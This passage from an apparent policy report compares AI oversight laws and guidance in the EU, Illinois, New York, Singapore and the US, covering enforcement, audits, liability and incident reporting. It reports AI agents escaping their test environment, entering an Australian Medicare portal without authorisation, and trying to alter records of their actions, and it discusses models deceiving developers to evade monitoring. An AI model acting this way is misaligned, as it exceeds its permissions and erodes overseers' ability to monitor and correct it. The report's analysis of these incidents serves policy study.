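The fines in the simulated market worked because a program compared every round of sales with the rules. Most laws have no such automatic check, so somebody has to notice a breach, prove it and impose a consequence, and a law can fail at any of these steps. The table looks at these three steps for five public instruments as they stood in early October 2026. They are the human-oversight duty in the European Union's AI Act, the Illinois and New York laws on the largest AI models, Singapore's guidance on agents, and the agent standards that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on.

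| Instrument | Status | Whom it binds | How a breach comes to light | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of high-risk systems | Inspections and requests for information | Fines and orders to correct |
| Illinois Act | Signed, with audits from January 2028 | Developers of the largest models | Yearly audit, incident reports, whistleblowers | Civil penalties |
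| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, applies from January 2027 | Developers of the largest models | Incident reports and a new state office | Civil penalties |
| Singapore's framework | Published in January 2026 | Nobody | No procedure | None of its own |
| NIST's agent standards | In preparation | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts them | No procedure | None of their own |

The three binding instruments do not yet apply, so nobody can have measured what they do in force.

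### The duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

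Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but the shopping assistant and the expense agent would not, so Article 14 would not have required anyone to approve the plane ticket.

These duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

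A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the duties until it significantly changes the design. How long an agent stays exempt depends largely on whether a new underlying model counts as such a change. If it does, most agents would lose the exemption quickly, because developers replace models often. Otherwise, an agent launched in November 2027 could stay exempt for years while its behaviour changed completely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

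The regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. This change is bad for oversight, since skilled programmers found far more of the planted defects than beginners did.

But enforcement became stronger. The EU's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order it to explain its system and appoint outside auditors. It supervises systems developed by the same company or corporate group that built the underlying model. That would include Claude Code, as far as the Act's duties apply to it. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a small firm's agent that runs on another company's model.

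### Can a duty to supervise make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He claimed that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require, as research on automation had already suggested, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can buy a faulty or controversial tool and answer its critics by pointing to the official who has the final say. When the tool makes an error, that official takes the blame, even though she had little chance of catching it.

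Green wrote about tools that advise officials, not about agents. The experiments in which people approved agents' dangerous commands support his first claim, and probably make it stronger. His second claim is harder to test, but a simple calculation shows when it would matter. Let *d* be the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer catches. Suppose that having a reviewer reassures an organisation so much that it lets its agent attempt *k* times as many dangerous actions. The harm is then

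*k* × (1 − *d*)

times what it would have been without the reviewer. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. At that rate, the reviewer reduces harm only if *k* stays below about 1.16, so an organisation that gave its agent 20 per cent more risky work would be worse off than if it had never hired her. With a reviewer who caught 90 per cent, *k* could rise to almost 10.

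The best reply to Green is that a law can require more than a human's presence. Article 14 requires systems that people can oversee *effectively*. On a strict reading, a developer whose overseers missed most planted errors would be in breach, and would have to redesign the agent, restrict it or keep it off the European market. The duty would then block flawed systems instead of excusing them. Human decision-makers can also do more than spot errors. A rejected job applicant can give them new facts and ask them to reconsider, and reviewing one contested rejection is much easier than finding one bad rejection among thousands.

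This reply is sound, but it depends on how regulators enforce the duty, and they have not yet started. If an inspector checks only that the agent has a stop button and a named overseer, Green's objection will hold. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. Regulators could bring Article 14 close to his proposal by requiring the results of a planted-error test.

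### What an auditor in Illinois would check

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about a twenty-fifth of that computation. A developer of a covered model must be audited if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that only deploys an agent has no duties under the bill, whatever its size.

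Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around its controls. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. Once a year, an auditor checks whether the developer has followed the framework and the law's other disclosure requirements. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days.

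These are serious safeguards for the auditor's independence, but the auditor only checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. The law therefore rewards developers for keeping their promises, but also gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose such a law had applied to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. If OpenAI's framework had promised to stop a test whenever an agent reached the internet, an auditor could have asked why staff let testing continue after the alert of 27 June. Without that promise, the auditor would have had no breach to report.

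A yearly audit is also slow, given that OpenAI's agents found a new way out of their environment a day after testing resumed. Two other provisions would work faster. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of internal risks, normally every three months. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns and send monthly updates to those who do, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff at OpenAI knew about the early warnings, so such a channel might have brought the warnings to senior managers sooner.

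The Illinois bill set a maximum penalty of 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. A million dollars is less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to need an audit. The EU's AI Office can charge a company that refuses an inspection up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. For a company with yearly revenue of 500 million dollars, that is up to about 68,000 dollars a day, which could exceed the Illinois maximum for a first violation after 15 days. The fine may matter less to an Illinois developer than a published report that customers, insurers and courts can read.

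New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not require audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that all developers of frontier models must publish a report about each model and notify the state of critical incidents, while large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the frameworks and reports are identical to those California requires under a law already in force. New York also adds an office within its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. This could be useful for agents because the office could ask developers for new kinds of information without waiting for the legislature.

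### Guidance written for agents

The state laws regulate developers of large models, whereas Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* addresses organisations that deploy agents. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes four kinds of measure that these organisations should take: choosing suitable tasks for an agent and limiting what it can access, deciding where a person must approve its actions, testing and controlling it throughout its life, and informing and training its users.

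This advice fits the cheesecake purchase better than any of the binding laws do. A deployer that followed it would have limited the assistant's spending or made it ask before buying a flight. But compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The ministry has invited organisations to submit case studies of responsible deployment. These could help others copy good practice, but companies whose agents failed are unlikely to submit any.

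NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Such standards are voluntary, but they can help audits, contracts and laws work. An auditor needs an agreed method of testing whether an agent stays within its permissions, and a buyer can write that method into a contract. A law can be delayed when the standards it needs are missing, as happened in the EU.

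### Who would pay for the plane ticket?

None of these measures would get the user a refund for the ticket to Japan. The Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, as Wilson Sonsini notes. The user would have to rely on ordinary contract and liability law, which varies between countries and which courts have barely begun to apply to agents.

The airline would probably keep the money, because it received a valid order and American law treats the assistant as the user's tool. US airlines must let customers hold or cancel a booking free of charge for 24 hours if the flight is at least a week away, but this user noticed too late.

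Her claim against the deployer would depend first on its terms of service. If they promised that the assistant would ask before any large purchase, the deployer broke its contract. If they disclaimed responsibility for mistakes, she would have to show that the disclaimer was invalid or find another basis for her claim. She could argue that the deployer was negligent. By the earlier calculation, reviewing the ticket was well worth the effort, which suggests that a careful deployer would have included an approval step. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, with no injury or property damage.

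A claim against the developer would be harder still, because she may have no contract with it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of carelessness. However, it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an unwanted plane ticket.

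Companies sometimes have to pay for their software's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The ruling helps people misled by a company's own system, but it may not help the cheesecake user, who sent her own assistant to the airline.

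She would most likely bear the loss, since 800 dollars is too little to justify an uncertain lawsuit. If she did sue, a court might consult the baseline of good practice that Shavit and colleagues proposed, although they distinguish it from the legal standard of care. They also mention other scholars' more radical proposal to make agents legal persons and require insurance for them. An insurer could then pay the user without first working out who was at fault.

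### Promises that companies can withdraw

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026), which is when a pause would most harm its competitive position.

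A law like the one in Illinois would not have prevented the change, because the bill lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the developer has to follow the old framework until it does so, so it cannot quietly ignore an inconvenient promise.

OpenAI provides a more encouraging case because its safety decisions delayed products. In September 2026 it shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it paused further training and testing of its most capable models with tools.

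These cases are also the best available evidence that a company's own tests can keep an unsafe agent away from the public. It is unclear how far they generalise. OpenAI acted after a series of embarrassing incidents and might have decided differently without them. Outsiders also hear mainly about the models that a company holds back, and cannot count those it released after similar results.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". The external auditor resembles the one in Illinois, but the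 attorney general there can sue for a penalty if a company fails to appoint one. Under the accord, the other signatories can only complain. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might still face action under other laws for deceiving its customers.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not discover this until August and did not notify the Australian government until September.

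Reporting deadlines usually limit only the second delay, between discovering an incident and reporting it. In Illinois, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). If OpenAI had found the access on 31 August and sent its notice on 2 September, it would have met even the 72-hour limit, although its agents had entered the portal more than two months earlier. To shorten the first delay, before discovery, a rule would have to make developers record where their agents connect and check those records promptly.

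It is doubtful whether the state laws would require any report of a case like this. The Illinois bill recognised four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
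- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives nearly the same wording for New York. Accessing a government website without injuring anyone fits none of these unless the agents also deceived OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify under the last, since agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, but lawyers could dispute whether this made a catastrophe more likely. Such narrow definitions spare regulators many trivial reports, but they also exclude near misses that regulators could learn from before anyone is hurt.

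A report under these laws would go to state officials, who do not have to pass it on to the organisation whose system the agent entered. Data-breach laws generally require whoever holds the data to report a breach, but that organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. A more useful rule for agents would require the developer or deployer to tell the affected organisation directly about any unauthorised access, even if it caused no harm. The organisation could then check its records while the evidence still existed and close the security gap.

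### What would show that a rule works?

The simulated market comes closest to measuring an effect, but it tested software rules on simulated firms. Older AI rules give some idea of what can go wrong with laws that depend on people to comply.

Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly audit for bias. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The rest may not have broken the law, because the law applies only when a tool substantially influences the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law. The Illinois thresholds of computation and revenue leave developers less room to judge for themselves whether they are covered, although a regulator may still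 need the developer's own figures for computation.

Even full compliance would not show that agents had become safer. Reported incidents will probably rise when a reporting law takes effect, because more companies will report them. Illinois plans to publish combined figures each year from January 2029, but with few developers and a narrow definition, the numbers may be too small to reveal a trend. It would be better to measure something the rule does not itself change, such as the share of planted errors that supervisors catch or the share of test attacks that succeed.

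The EU's rules could unintentionally allow a useful test of Article 14. From December 2027, new high-risk systems will have to meet its requirements, while older ones of the same kind may remain exempt. Researchers could plant the same errors in both and see whether overseers of the new systems catch more. They would have to account for other differences between the old and new systems, and companies would have to give them access.

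### Binding rules now, or evidence first?

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, thinks policymakers should collect evidence before they prescribe how agents must work. Its *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* argues that too little is known about how people will use agents or what effects agents will have. It lists 12 main research questions and 45 narrower ones, and recommends testbeds and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. It also notes that slow adoption had given governments time to prepare.

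Others want binding rules now. In September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in the United States. The case for urgency has grown since the Partnership on AI made its recommendations, because agents have now broken into the systems of organisations that never agreed to take part in a test. Waiting also lets companies build their products and habits around the absence of rules, and they later resist changing them.

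But the approval experiments support the Partnership on AI's argument. A legislator who wanted to make coding agents safe in 2025 might well have required a person to approve every command. That rule would have sounded strict, but it would have made a weak safeguard mandatory and might have prevented companies from replacing it with a better automated check.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because some binding rules produce evidence. Duties to keep logs, report unauthorised access and admit auditors would supply facts that sandboxes cannot, without dictating how an agent must work. Companies choose whether to enter a sandbox, and few would volunteer a case like the Medicare portal. Those that do enter behave well because a regulator is watching. It makes sense to impose these duties now and to delay detailed requirements for an agent's design until someone has tested them.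 Simple limits on irreversible actions need not wait, because they do not depend on anyone's attention.

DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft US federal bill under which the government would license independent organisations to audit the largest developers. It also describes a Virginia law that orders officials to study whether such a system is feasible and what effects it would have. Audits in Illinois will start in 2028.
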